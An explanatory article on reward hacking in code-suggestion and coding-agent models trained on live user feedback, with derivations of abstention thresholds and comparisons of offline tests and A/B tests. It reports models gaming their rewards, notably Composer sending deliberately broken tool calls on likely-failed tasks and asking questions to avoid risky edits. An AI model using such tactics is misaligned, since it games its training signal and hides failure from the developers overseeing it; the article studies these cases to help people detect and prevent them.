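# Reward hacking in models trained on live user feedback, and how well offline tests predict what users accept

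## What is online reinforcement learning from users, and what is reward hacking?

Online reinforcement learning from users means training an AI model after its release, using the reactions of the people who use it. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the online version, the developer's software calculates the scores from what users do, such as keeping a suggested line of code or giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up. Reward hacking occurs when the model gets better at earning high scores without getting better at what the scores are meant to measure.

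In the code editor Cursor, for example, a model called Tab predicts the programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move to another spot in the file. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or reject it by continuing to type. Sometimes the editor shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on these outcomes.

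The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to an output and tries to raise. For Tab, an accepted suggestion receives a positive reward, a rejected one a negative reward, and *abstention*, the choice to suggest nothing, receives zero. Cursor can observe the user's keypress but not whether the edit helped, so the keypress serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. The *acceptance rate*, accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown, is also a proxy. *Live-feedback training* is reinforcement learning whose reward comes from real users of the deployed model.

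### The policy gradient and on-policy data

Cursor updates Tab with a policy-gradient method. Write s for the situation (the state of the programmer's code), a for the output, θ for the model's adjustable weights, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the policy gives to output a in situation s, and R(s, a) for the reward. The average reward J(θ) depends on the weights. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, is

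∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

where E is the average over the situations that arise and the outputs that the policy produces in them. In words: for each output the model actually produced, find the change of weights that would make it more probable, multiply that change by the reward, average over many outputs, and move the weights a little way in the resulting direction. Nobody needs a theory of how users decide, because the reward enters only as a number. That is convenient, and it is also a weakness, since a keypress from a careful programmer and one from a careless programmer count the same.

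The formula takes one line of calculus. Average reward is the sum, over situations and outputs, of P(s) · π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a), where P(s) is how often situation s arises. Only π depends on the weights, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. The π that remains in front turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own outputs, which engineers can estimate by watching a sample of them. (There is a simplification here: P(s) stays fixed, although in practice each accepted edit changes the code on which the next suggestion depends.)

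That leftover π is why training needs *on-policy data*, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that training is about to update. Suppose the old version offered a long rewrite in 1% of cases and the new one does so in 30%. The old log holds very few reactions to long rewrites, and an average over it gives them a thirtieth of the weight they should now have. Reweighting the log can correct for a small drift, but the weights become erratic as the two versions diverge. So Cursor has to release each new version to users to learn how they react to it. Its model Composer is a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) adds that off-policy training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still improves the objective.

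### One live training cycle

Each training cycle for Composer starts with a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights, that is already serving users. Software in the editor records how people respond to the model, and data pipelines carry these records to the training system, which converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction into rewards and uses them to update all the weights. Engineers then check the new version for unexpected regressions by running it through their test suites, including CursorBench, the company's own collection of coding tasks. If they find no significant regression, they deploy the new version and the cycle repeats.

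The whole process took about five hours in March 2026. For Tab, in September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint to users and collect enough reactions for the next update, though this covers slightly less of the process than the five hours measured for Composer. Tab was then handling over 400 million requests a day, so if traffic were even, a cycle would include about 25 to 33 million requests, only some of which lead to a visible suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other language model providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. These are all Cursor's own figures.

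Turning a user's reaction into a reward involves choices that are easy to overlook. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the team behind the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, describes rebuilding Cursor's method with an open-source editor plugin. Pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, while making any other edit or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab counts as rejecting it. This rule records a rejection when a programmer merely steps away from the keyboard, and an acceptance even when a programmer takes a poor suggestion because it is quicker to fix than to retype.

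### Why the live signal is noisy

A live request normally yields one output and one reaction. In a simulator, the developer can have the policy attempt the same task as many times as the budget allows. Microsoft engineers trained the model behind GitHub Copilot's inline code suggestions this way (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026). They used batches of 64 tasks, sampled eight outputs for each task, marked each output pass or fail, and compared it with a baseline computed from the outputs for the same task. If six of the eight pass and the baseline is the plain average of their scores (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), the baseline is 0.75, so each pass counts for +0.25 and each failure for −0.75. If all eight pass, the comparison gives no information, and training skips the task.

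Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, compares several outputs for the same input and uses subtraction to remove the difficulty of the task from the score. Live feedback does not allow this, because there is no record of how a user would have reacted to a different output. A user who accepts a closing bracket and one who accepts a forty-line function each send back a single yes. The RLinf team therefore had to give up GRPO and use the raw reward. They accepted the higher variance and limited the size of each update to keep training stable.

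Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's live objective was noisy even with on-policy data and needed large batches before progress became visible. Distinguishing a 30% acceptance rate from a 31% one at two standard errors takes roughly 17,000 reactions to each version, assuming the reactions are independent.

Cursor's training signal is noisy, but it comes from real users. A simulator can fairly faithfully reproduce the computer on which an agent runs commands. The person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to reproduce, and models that simulate users introduce their own errors.

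### Three sources of reward

Developers use "learning from users" to describe training setups that differ in who or what scores the output. The reward used to train Tab and Composer comes directly from the reactions of the live users who saw the output.

A developer can instead train a *reward model* on human judgements or reactions to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the reward. The policy can then train on outputs no user has seen, but it can also drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, compares this method with direct feedback. In A/B tests, training on a reward model raised watch time by 0.537% and video views by 0.505%, while training on user feedback raised them by 0.610% and 0.647%. The OneRec team also expected direct feedback to reduce reward hacking, reasoning that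 it reflects real preferences. This argument is only partly convincing, because although direct feedback removes the reward model's errors, watching a video for longer is still a proxy for having wanted to see it.

GitHub Copilot's 2026 model was trained under a third arrangement, in which a *grader* (a program, a language model or both) scores outputs in place of a user. Microsoft's engineers tuned the grader's instructions using records of which earlier suggestions users had accepted or dismissed. Users didn't see the outputs the model produced in training, so the engineers could sample eight for every task.

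Work described as online reinforcement learning from user feedback may not use feedback from real users. RLinf describes its work this way, and the team built a system for it, but they had too few users and had a language model score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average test score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, higher than that of a model in the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. A language model also assigned the test scores, so the result is evidence that training improved ratings from this kind of judge, but it doesn't show how programmers would have responded to the completions.

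### Reward hacking

Definitions of reward hacking usually start from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes an objective function with a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might shut off its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans. If the designer notices that a hard-working robot uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach consumption, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it when the measure is optimised hard.

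Their list of causes also includes feedback loops, which are especially relevant to live products. Suppose an advertising system uses clicks to find the most useful ads and shows popular ads in larger type. The larger type draws more clicks to those ads, so the clicks, though genuine, are no longer a good measure of usefulness.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea in formal terms. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average reward under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

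J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true reward is twice as high. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom also omits a room, but it is unhackable because it never gives one choice of rooms a higher score than another whose true reward is higher.

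As a hypothetical example of reward hacking in a code editor, suppose one policy shows 100 suggestions, users accept 40, and each accepted suggestion saves ten seconds. Another policy shows 100 trivial suggestions, users accept 60, and each accepted suggestion saves two seconds. The second policy raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 60% but reduces the time saved from 400 seconds to 120.

The main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions according to probabilities), every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have genuinely different weights, and the policy can shift its probabilities freely, some shift will raise one and lower the other. A language model is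 a stochastic policy, so the theorem is relevant to it, though training explores only a small fraction of the possible policies.

A proxy reward is therefore hackable if some change in the model's behaviour would raise it while lowering the true reward, whether or not training finds that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that limited optimisation of a hackable proxy may be safe. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some published cases, the proxy and true rewards rise together at first and then the true reward collapses, so early gains are only weak evidence that further training is safe.

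A more recent survey of such cases, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), separates flawed reward signals from under-constrained environments, where the reward is reasonable but a bug or an omission lets the model bypass the task. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, but the distinction still helps in deciding whether to change the reward or close a loophole. Both problems can occur in training on live feedback. Acceptance can be a poor measure of usefulness, and the software that records users' reactions can have loopholes. Composer, for example, avoided penalties by issuing broken commands, which the data pipeline discarded.

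Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving. Their argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, in which case, they say, raising it must produce a better model. The theorem shows how hard that condition is to meet. When it isn't met, no one can act on users' annoyance until it shows up in some measurement other than the reward.

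### Offline evaluations and A/B tests

Developers look for such measurements in two ways. An *offline evaluation* runs the model on recorded or constructed cases without exposing users to it. An *A/B test* randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version.

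Offline evaluations are fast. Microsoft's engineers screened a checkpoint every 100 training steps on just 19 cases, and passed only the promising ones to larger benchmarks, then to human testing, and finally to A/B tests. Most of those A/B tests ran for at least a week, partly to even out differences between weekdays. More than thirty of Composer's five-hour cycles fit in a week. A company that redeploys at that pace cannot wait for a week-long experiment on every version, so it usually has to rely on offline tests to decide whether to release an update.

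But an offline suite does not involve users. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that experiments on live traffic catch regressions in which an agent's output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it. A/B tests also measure proxies, and a model that shows more suggestions may get more acceptances simply by interrupting more often. Microsoft's team therefore set *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse even if the target metric improves. These include dismissed suggestions and *accepted and retained characters*, the characters a user accepts and has not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes.

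Offline benchmarks and online experiments can miss the same error. While working on the Copilot model, the engineers used it themselves and found that it sometimes inserted the right code in the wrong place, which neither kind of test had caught.

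## How does a penalty for rejected suggestions teach a model when to stay silent?

The relative sizes of Tab's rewards for acceptance, rejection and silence determine how likely acceptance must be before a suggestion is worth showing.

### The threshold

Let a be the reward for acceptance, c the size of the penalty for rejection, and p the chance that the user accepts. Showing the suggestion earns, on average,

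p · a − (1 − p) · c = p · (a + c) − c

Silence earns 0, so showing pays only when

p > c / (a + c)

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection. The threshold is 25%, and the expected reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, where p is its chance of acceptance. The expected reward is 0.35 for a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance, 0.05 for one with a 30% chance, and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the best policy shows the first two and withholds the third. Rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same threshold, because it depends only on the ratio between them. Without a penalty, the threshold is 0, and the best policy shows every suggestion that has any chance of acceptance.

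The threshold differs from the acceptance rate. If those three kinds of suggestion come up equally often, a policy that shows the first two has an acceptance rate of 45%. It could reach 60% by also withholding the middle kind, but it would lose 0.05 of reward each time. Rewarding each suggestion therefore has an advantage over rewarding the rate, which a model can always improve by speaking only when it is almost certain to be right.

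Nobody tells the model what p is. Under the basic policy gradient, an output with zero reward contributes nothing to the update, so training never reinforces silence directly. Rejections make a suggestion less probable in similar situations, and silence gains because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability q, and an adjustable number z sets q through the usual S-shaped curve, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward then changes with z at the rate

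q · (1 − q) · (p − 0.25)

The last factor pushes the model towards showing or silence, depending on which side of the threshold p falls. The other two make learning slow when q is close to 0. A model that has nearly stopped making some kind of suggestion gets few reactions to it, so it is slow to recover if users start wanting it. Learning is also slow near the threshold, though mistakes there lose little reward. At p = 0.3, it takes about 340 reactions to establish, at two standard errors, that showing is better than silence. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that Tab forms some internal estimate of whether acceptance is likely enough, but they leave forming it to the training process.

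Cursor's production reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and suggesting more. The post does not give the formula, but a made-up one shows how size can move the threshold. If accepting n lines earns 0.75n and a rejection still costs 0.25, the threshold is 25% for one line and 10% for three. If the penalty also grows in proportion to n, the threshold stays at 25% for every length. If only the penalty grows, the threshold for three lines is 50%.

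A good reason to count size is that a flat reward favours short suggestions, since the first line of a correct answer is more likely to be accepted than the whole answer. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Copilot logs to predict acceptance, then used it to score every truncation of the correct solutions to 164 Python problems. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the top-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the remaining text in more than 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was a single token. The logs contained only Copilot's suggestions, so some of this bias may come from Copilot.

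### What Tab gained

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and the two models handled similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. For the same requests, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49.

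A well-placed threshold should produce this result. But the new model may have replaced some long, useful suggestions with short, easy ones, since both count the same in the calculation. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't say whether the figures come from an A/B test, and they give no margin of error or measure of how much accepted code users kept.

Training without live feedback can produce similar numbers. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes training on recorded editing sessions and on a language model's grades, and reports A/B results for two releases. After developers complained that the tool showed too many suggestions, the May 2025 release showed them 18.8% less often. The acceptance rate rose by 23.2%, so the overall rate of accepted suggestions was about the same as before (0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00). For the November release,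 the changes were −24.5% and +26.5%, which put the overall rate at 0.96 times its previous level. Tab's figures are therefore decent evidence that its reward produces restraint, but weak evidence that restraint requires rewards from live users.

### Separate display filters

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train a smaller one to decide when suggestions should appear. Early versions of Copilot did this. Parth Thakkar's *copilot internals* (2022) reverse-engineered its editor extension and found a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with 11 inputs. These included the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score and a closing one lowered it. If the score fell below 15%, the extension did not request a suggestion from the main model.

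Cursor's engineers guess that the filter's score estimated the chance that a user would accept a suggestion. If so, a 15% cut-off makes sense when the benefit of one acceptance offsets the harm of between five and six rejections, whereas a 25% cut-off implies that it offsets the harm of three. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reports that a later version of the filter, which used more of the developer's context, raised the acceptance rate by 6% in relative terms.

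Where should such a cut-off come from? Mozannar and colleagues derive one from the programmer's time. Suppose checking a suggestion takes V seconds and waiting for it takes τ. If the programmer accepts it, editing it takes E seconds, and otherwise writing the code by hand takes W. Showing it saves time on average only when

p > (V + τ) / (W − E)

This is the earlier threshold with time saved as the reward. A rejection wastes V + τ, and an acceptance saves W − E − V − τ. If writing takes 20 seconds, editing 5 and checking 3, with no wait, the cut-off is a 20% chance of acceptance. For a smaller edit that takes 8 seconds to write and 2 to fix, with the same checking time, the cut-off is 50%, so a single fixed penalty can't be right for both.

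In practice, the team's best estimator of checking time explained only 13% of the variance, so they instead predicted acceptance and applied fixed cut-offs. They used two weeks of data from 535 Microsoft programmers working in Python, covering about 169,000 suggestions. One classifier used only the code and could prevent a suggestion from being generated, while a second also used the suggestion itself. Together they could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

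Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect this estimate to be too high. Their formula seems to overestimate the rate. If programmers had accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, then for every 100 suggestions, the filter hides 52.9, including 4.6 that were accepted. That leaves 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions, a rate of 38%, and the filter hides about a fifth of everything programmers accepted. The evaluation is also retrospective, so it can't measure how programmers would have behaved if they had seen fewer suggestions.

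Programmers can react differently to the same suggestion in the same code, depending on what they are doing. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 21 programmers watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy when given those labels and 61.9% without them. An editor doesn't have the labels, so any threshold it learns averages over people who want help and those who want to be left alone.

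### JetBrains' control models

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers that JetBrains, which makes programming editors, tested on live users. Each is built from many small decision trees. A trigger model determines whether to generate a completion, using data such as typing speed, and a filter model determines whether to show the result. There was room to cut many completions, since only 31% of those generated reached the screen and users accepted only 31% of those shown.

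Offline, the team compared these classifiers with larger neural networks that also read the code, on about 28,000 completions from 98 users. They allowed the models to block between 1% and 20% of the completions that users had accepted. At some settings the neural networks could block more completions while losing less accepted text, but they improved the acceptance rate less. JetBrains deployed the tree-based models, partly because they were faster and raised fewer privacy concerns. The A/B tests gave these relative changes:

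| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 / 127 | 111 / 94 | 95 / 62 | 1,740 / 1,771 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancellations per suggestion shown | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |
| Completions generated | not reported | not reported | not reported | −13.8% |

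\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The filters raised the acceptance rate by a third to a half, but the share of code that came from completion fell in all three languages. None of these drops is statistically significant on its own, but it would be unwise to treat them as zero, because the groups were small, all three languages showed a drop, and the offline tests had found the same trade-off. Fixed rules blocking code that would not compile probably inflated the filters' results slightly.

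Withholding a completion changes what the user does next, which affects later completions in the session. The offline method doesn't account for this. The team chose a cut-off for the trigger model that blocked about 20% of completions, yet the number generated per user fell by only 13.8%. If the blocking rate held, users must have created about 8% more opportunities for a completion. The calculation for Tab above has the same weakness, because it treats the old and new models' requests as alike.

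Developers can move a filter's cut-off without retraining the main model, and a trigger avoids generating text that nobody will see. But a filter can only remove suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain considered filtering viable but chose reinforcement learning because they wanted to use Tab's own understanding of code and stop it producing bad suggestions in the first place. Filters also limit the data available to train them, since users can't react to suggestions they never see. JetBrains has to disable its existing models to collect unbiased data for new ones, which noticeably worsens the product. De Moor and colleagues themselves describe Tab's method as promising and suggest that it could replace a separate trigger. Neither company compares the two approaches on the same users.

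### Counting the user's reading effort

The penalty c stands for the cost of an interruption, and few researchers have tried to measure it. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, built it into the reward for a system that completes ordinary text. For a suggestion of L characters, the reward is (1 − α) · L − β if the user accepts it and −α · L − β if the user ignores it. Here α is the effort of reading each character and β the fixed effort of moving the eyes, both measured against the time it takes to write one character. Showing pays when

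p > α + β / L

The researchers first estimated that a user needs 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move their eyes and 521 to write a character. These estimates put the threshold at about 10% for a five-character suggestion and 19% for a single character.

They also asked whether the model should look ahead. Suppose the user has typed "th" and might equally well want "this" or "they". One more letter would settle it, so a model that looks ahead might wait instead of guessing. They calculated that waiting can be better, but only when reading a suggestion takes far more effort than they first estimated. In simulations with users who made no typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion, the best reinforcement learning method had an average reward of 9.37 per sentence, compared with 9.27 for a fixed 30% confidence threshold, a difference within the margin of error. Another method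 saved the most typing but had a lower reward because it made more wrong suggestions.

Nine people then typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, with no clear effect of length. When the researchers put these delays into the simulation, the best threshold was zero, which means always showing the top suggestion. Chitnis and colleagues point out that users don't like suggestions that are always on, so something other than typing speed must matter to them.

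The zero arises partly because the figures come from different settings. The 521 milliseconds per character came from a system for handwriting with muscle signals, while the delays came from people at keyboards, who usually type much faster. But even at 200 milliseconds per character, the threshold for a five-character suggestion would be only about 5%. A more important limitation is that the participants were copying sentences, so they had no train of thought to lose, whereas a programmer may have to read several lines of unfamiliar code and then remember what they were about to do.

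### Copilot's long-distance edits

Unnecessary suggestions are more disruptive when they are far from the cursor. In early 2025, Copilot could suggest edits only within a few lines of where the developer was working. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes extending this range to the whole file. If a developer renames a function, Copilot might propose jumping to a call 200 lines below. A correct jump saves effort, but an unnecessary one breaks the developer's flow and makes them less likely to trust the next suggestion.

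The team trained a separate model to choose the location, using recordings of developers moving through files. Colleagues who tried it found that it jumped too often, which was distracting even when the direction was right. The training data contained far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping, so the team added more, such as moments when the developer was halfway through typing a name. After retraining, the model was more accurate at both jumping and staying put.

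In an A/B test against the short-range version, developers wrote 23% more code through edit suggestions, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Unfamiliarity with the new feature may explain part of that difference. The team still concluded that the model needed more restraint, and added a stage of reinforcement learning. This stage rewarded the model for predicting a location close to where the developer's cursor went next, and penalised unnecessary or badly timed jumps. Duvvur and colleagues report that the retrained model increased the code written through suggestions and reduced rejections, but they give no figures for either change.

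This reward has an advantage over accept-or-reject feedback because a recording shows what the developer did when no suggestion was on the screen. If the developer stayed on the same line, staying was correct, and training can reward it directly. But the developer's next move isn't always the most useful one. A jump would help most when the developer has forgotten to update a distant call, but the recording won't show a move there.

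*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a separate grader, added later, for cases where the model stayed silent. When the reference answer contained an edit and the model offered none, a language model judged whether abstaining was reasonable. A score of 0.5 was enough to pass, compared with 0.8 for an actual edit. The paper found that leniency towards silence in ambiguous cases produced models that did better with users. A change to the editor, with no change to the model, also reduced interruptions. When the editor stopped bringing back suggestions that users had ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.40%.

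A model can also stay silent too often. GitHub's first model for next edit suggestions, trained on finished code changes, often suggested nothing and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Some developers later asked for fewer suggestions and others for more, so any single threshold for making suggestions is a compromise.

### What the threshold assumes

The derivation assumes that an accepted suggestion has value and a rejected one has none. But a developer may accept code that later proves useless, or reject a suggestion that still reminds them of the function they needed. Rejections are ambiguous in customer support too. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) examines 9,370 actions that staff rejected over four days, and attributes 37.2% of the rejections to personal preference or optional steps. Such rejections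 are useful for teaching a model when to interrupt, since the person didn't want the suggestion, but using them to teach it what to suggest can make it avoid correct answers.

Scoring silence as zero is also a choice. It is reasonable if a user who sees no suggestion carries on as before, but some users are waiting for help. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, look for evidence of this in manual requests. They count each time a developer presses a key to ask for a completion as a moment when the tool should have offered one, even if the developer then rejects the result.

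If the reward for silence is r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (c + r) / (a + c). With Cursor's illustrative numbers, a reward of −0.05 for silence would lower the threshold from 25% to 20%, and +0.05 would raise it to 30%. Researchers have used both positive and negative values of r. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a language model a fixed positive reward for abandoning an answer and adjusts the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to modify the software around an AI agent. On several benchmarks, it subtracts 0.05 when the model declines to make a change, to encourage the model to explore.

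The last assumption is that the software assigning the rewards scores every kind of output correctly, including failures. When a suggestion has a 10% chance of acceptance, showing it loses 0.15 on average, so anything that earns zero is better. Deliberate silence earns zero, but so might a malformed output or one that the system fails to record, as with Composer's broken commands. If these failures do earn zero, the penalty that teaches the model to stay silent also encourages it to malfunction.

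## How do models avoid penalties and collect unearned rewards?

Composer carries out a request by sending tool calls, which are instructions to read a file, edit it or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, such as one naming a tool that doesn't exist. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to send invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those examples.

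### Broken tool calls

Cursor hasn't published the rewards involved, but it has given illustrative numbers for Tab of 0.75 for success and −0.25 for failure. With those rewards, attempting a task that has a 10% chance of success earns −0.15 on average. A discarded call earns 0, so the model scores higher by making one than by attempting the task.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives the same 0.25 penalty as any other failure, trying is better by 0.10. Trying is then better on every task with any chance of success, because a failed attempt is penalized no more than a broken call.

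Jackson and colleagues call this behaviour deliberate, but training can produce it without any planning by the model. When penalties make failed attempts less likely, broken calls gain some of the lost probability, as silence does in Tab, and no penalty ever reduces it again.

The strength of this pressure depends on the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. Cursor has not said what baseline it uses in live training, if any. The derivation below, which is not Cursor's, applies the ordinary policy gradient to a model that makes one choice, whether to attempt the task or break the call.

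Let d be the probability of a broken call, set by an adjustable number z through the same S-shaped curve as Tab's chance of showing a suggestion. Let m be the average reward of an attempt and b the baseline. Attempts occur with probability 1 − d, and a small increase in z changes the log-probability of an attempt at the rate −d. Broken calls contribute nothing because the pipeline has thrown them away. The average update to z is therefore

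(1 − d) · (m − b) · (−d) = d · (1 − d) · (b − m)

Broken calls become more common whenever b is greater than m. With no baseline, b is 0 and m is −0.15, so the last factor, b − m, is 0.15 and the model learns to make more broken calls. Without a baseline, this happens on every task with less than a 25% chance of success, which is also the threshold below which Tab should make no suggestion.

A baseline shared across tasks can strengthen the incentive to break the call, because discarding an output has the same effect on the update as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. If the average reward over all tasks is 0.2, the last factor rises to 0.35, and the model does better by breaking the call on any task where its chance of success is below 45%. Similarly, if a school gave absent pupils the class average, pupils who expected a below-average mark would do better by staying at home.

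To a first approximation, the pressure disappears if the baseline is the mean reward of the kept outputs for the same task. Suppose the model tries a task eight times, breaks two calls, succeeds once and fails five times. The six kept outputs have a mean reward of −0.083. The success scores 0.833 above that mean and the five failures each score 0.167 below it, so their effects on the choice between trying the task and breaking the call cancel out. If the pipeline gives broken calls a reward of −0.25 instead of dropping them, the baseline doesn't matter. The update becomes d · (1 − d) · (−0.25 − m), which is negative whenever the task has some chance of success.

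Live use rarely allows a same-task baseline because each request gets only one reaction. Cursor does sample several outputs per prompt when it trains Composer in simulated environments, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). For live requests, a developer could train a second model to predict each request's expected reward and use that prediction as the baseline, but this would remove the pressure only to the extent that the predictions were accurate.

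### When a same-task baseline fails

The cancellation also assumes that all attempts at a task are alike. Suppose the model begins half its attempts with a good approach, which succeeds 50% of the time, and half with a poor one, which succeeds 10% of the time. The average rewards are 0.25 and −0.15 respectively, so the same-task baseline is 0.05. A model that can recognise a poor start gains by breaking the call at that point. If it always does so, the average reward of its kept outputs rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but its successes per 100 attempts fall from 30 to 25.

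An experiment with cut-off answers had a similar result. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. An answer that reaches the limit is cut off before its conclusion, so it can't be marked correct. When the team discarded these answers and computed the baseline from the finished answers to the same problem, the finished answers became more accurate. But more and more answers were cut off, and the model's overall accuracy in training fell. The team regards this as a form of reward hacking.

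Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. The proposed explanation is that discarding unfinished answers lets training raise the accuracy of finished answers while lowering the share that finish. The experiment doesn't show that the model was abandoning poor starts, since answers might also have grown because longer reasoning is more accurate. In either case, the number of discarded outputs rose despite a same-task baseline.

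The team also tried leaving unfinished answers out of the update while still counting them as zeros in the baseline. The results fell between discarding them entirely and treating them as ordinary failures. This matches the derivation above, because the zeros pull the baseline below the average for finished answers, which makes finishing slightly more attractive. The team settled on counting unfinished answers as failures. The model's answers became shorter, but this did not hold back its improvement when the team later raised the limit.

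Developers have sensible reasons for discarding data. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, points out that penalising an answer for being cut off can mislead the model about sound reasoning. The paper first tested removing such answers from the update, then proposed a penalty that depends on length. Later results are mixed. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), discarding more of the cut-off answers made output length grow faster, while discarding only those that met further conditions, such as containing no repetition, gave more stable training and better final performance. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding over-long attempts in small-scale tests and kept them when training Composer 2.

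Discarding data can also harm training when the model isn't exploiting anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers hit the length limit and were discarded. This removed most of the batch and left too few outputs per task to compare, so the reward stopped improving. The training loss didn't show the cause, and a developer who saw only the flat reward curve could easily look for the fault in the model. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

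A rise in broken calls does not always mean that the model is avoiding a penalty. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on training research agents, reports that a small model collapsed into sending large numbers of malformed calls after about 40 training steps when the software answered such calls with an error message and let the model continue. The paper treats this as instability. Cursor's explanation of Composer's behaviour is more specific, because the broken calls appeared on tasks the model was likely to fail, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

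Counting a broken tool call as a failure works less well in long sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one call to a missing tool, among hundreds of valid calls, has little effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore added feedback at the point of the mistake when training Composer 2.5. The training software inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next output. For that turn only, it then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

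### Questions instead of edits

Including broken calls as negative examples removes one way for a coding agent to get zero reward instead of a penalty, but there are others. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. At one point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it would not be penalised for code it hadn't written.

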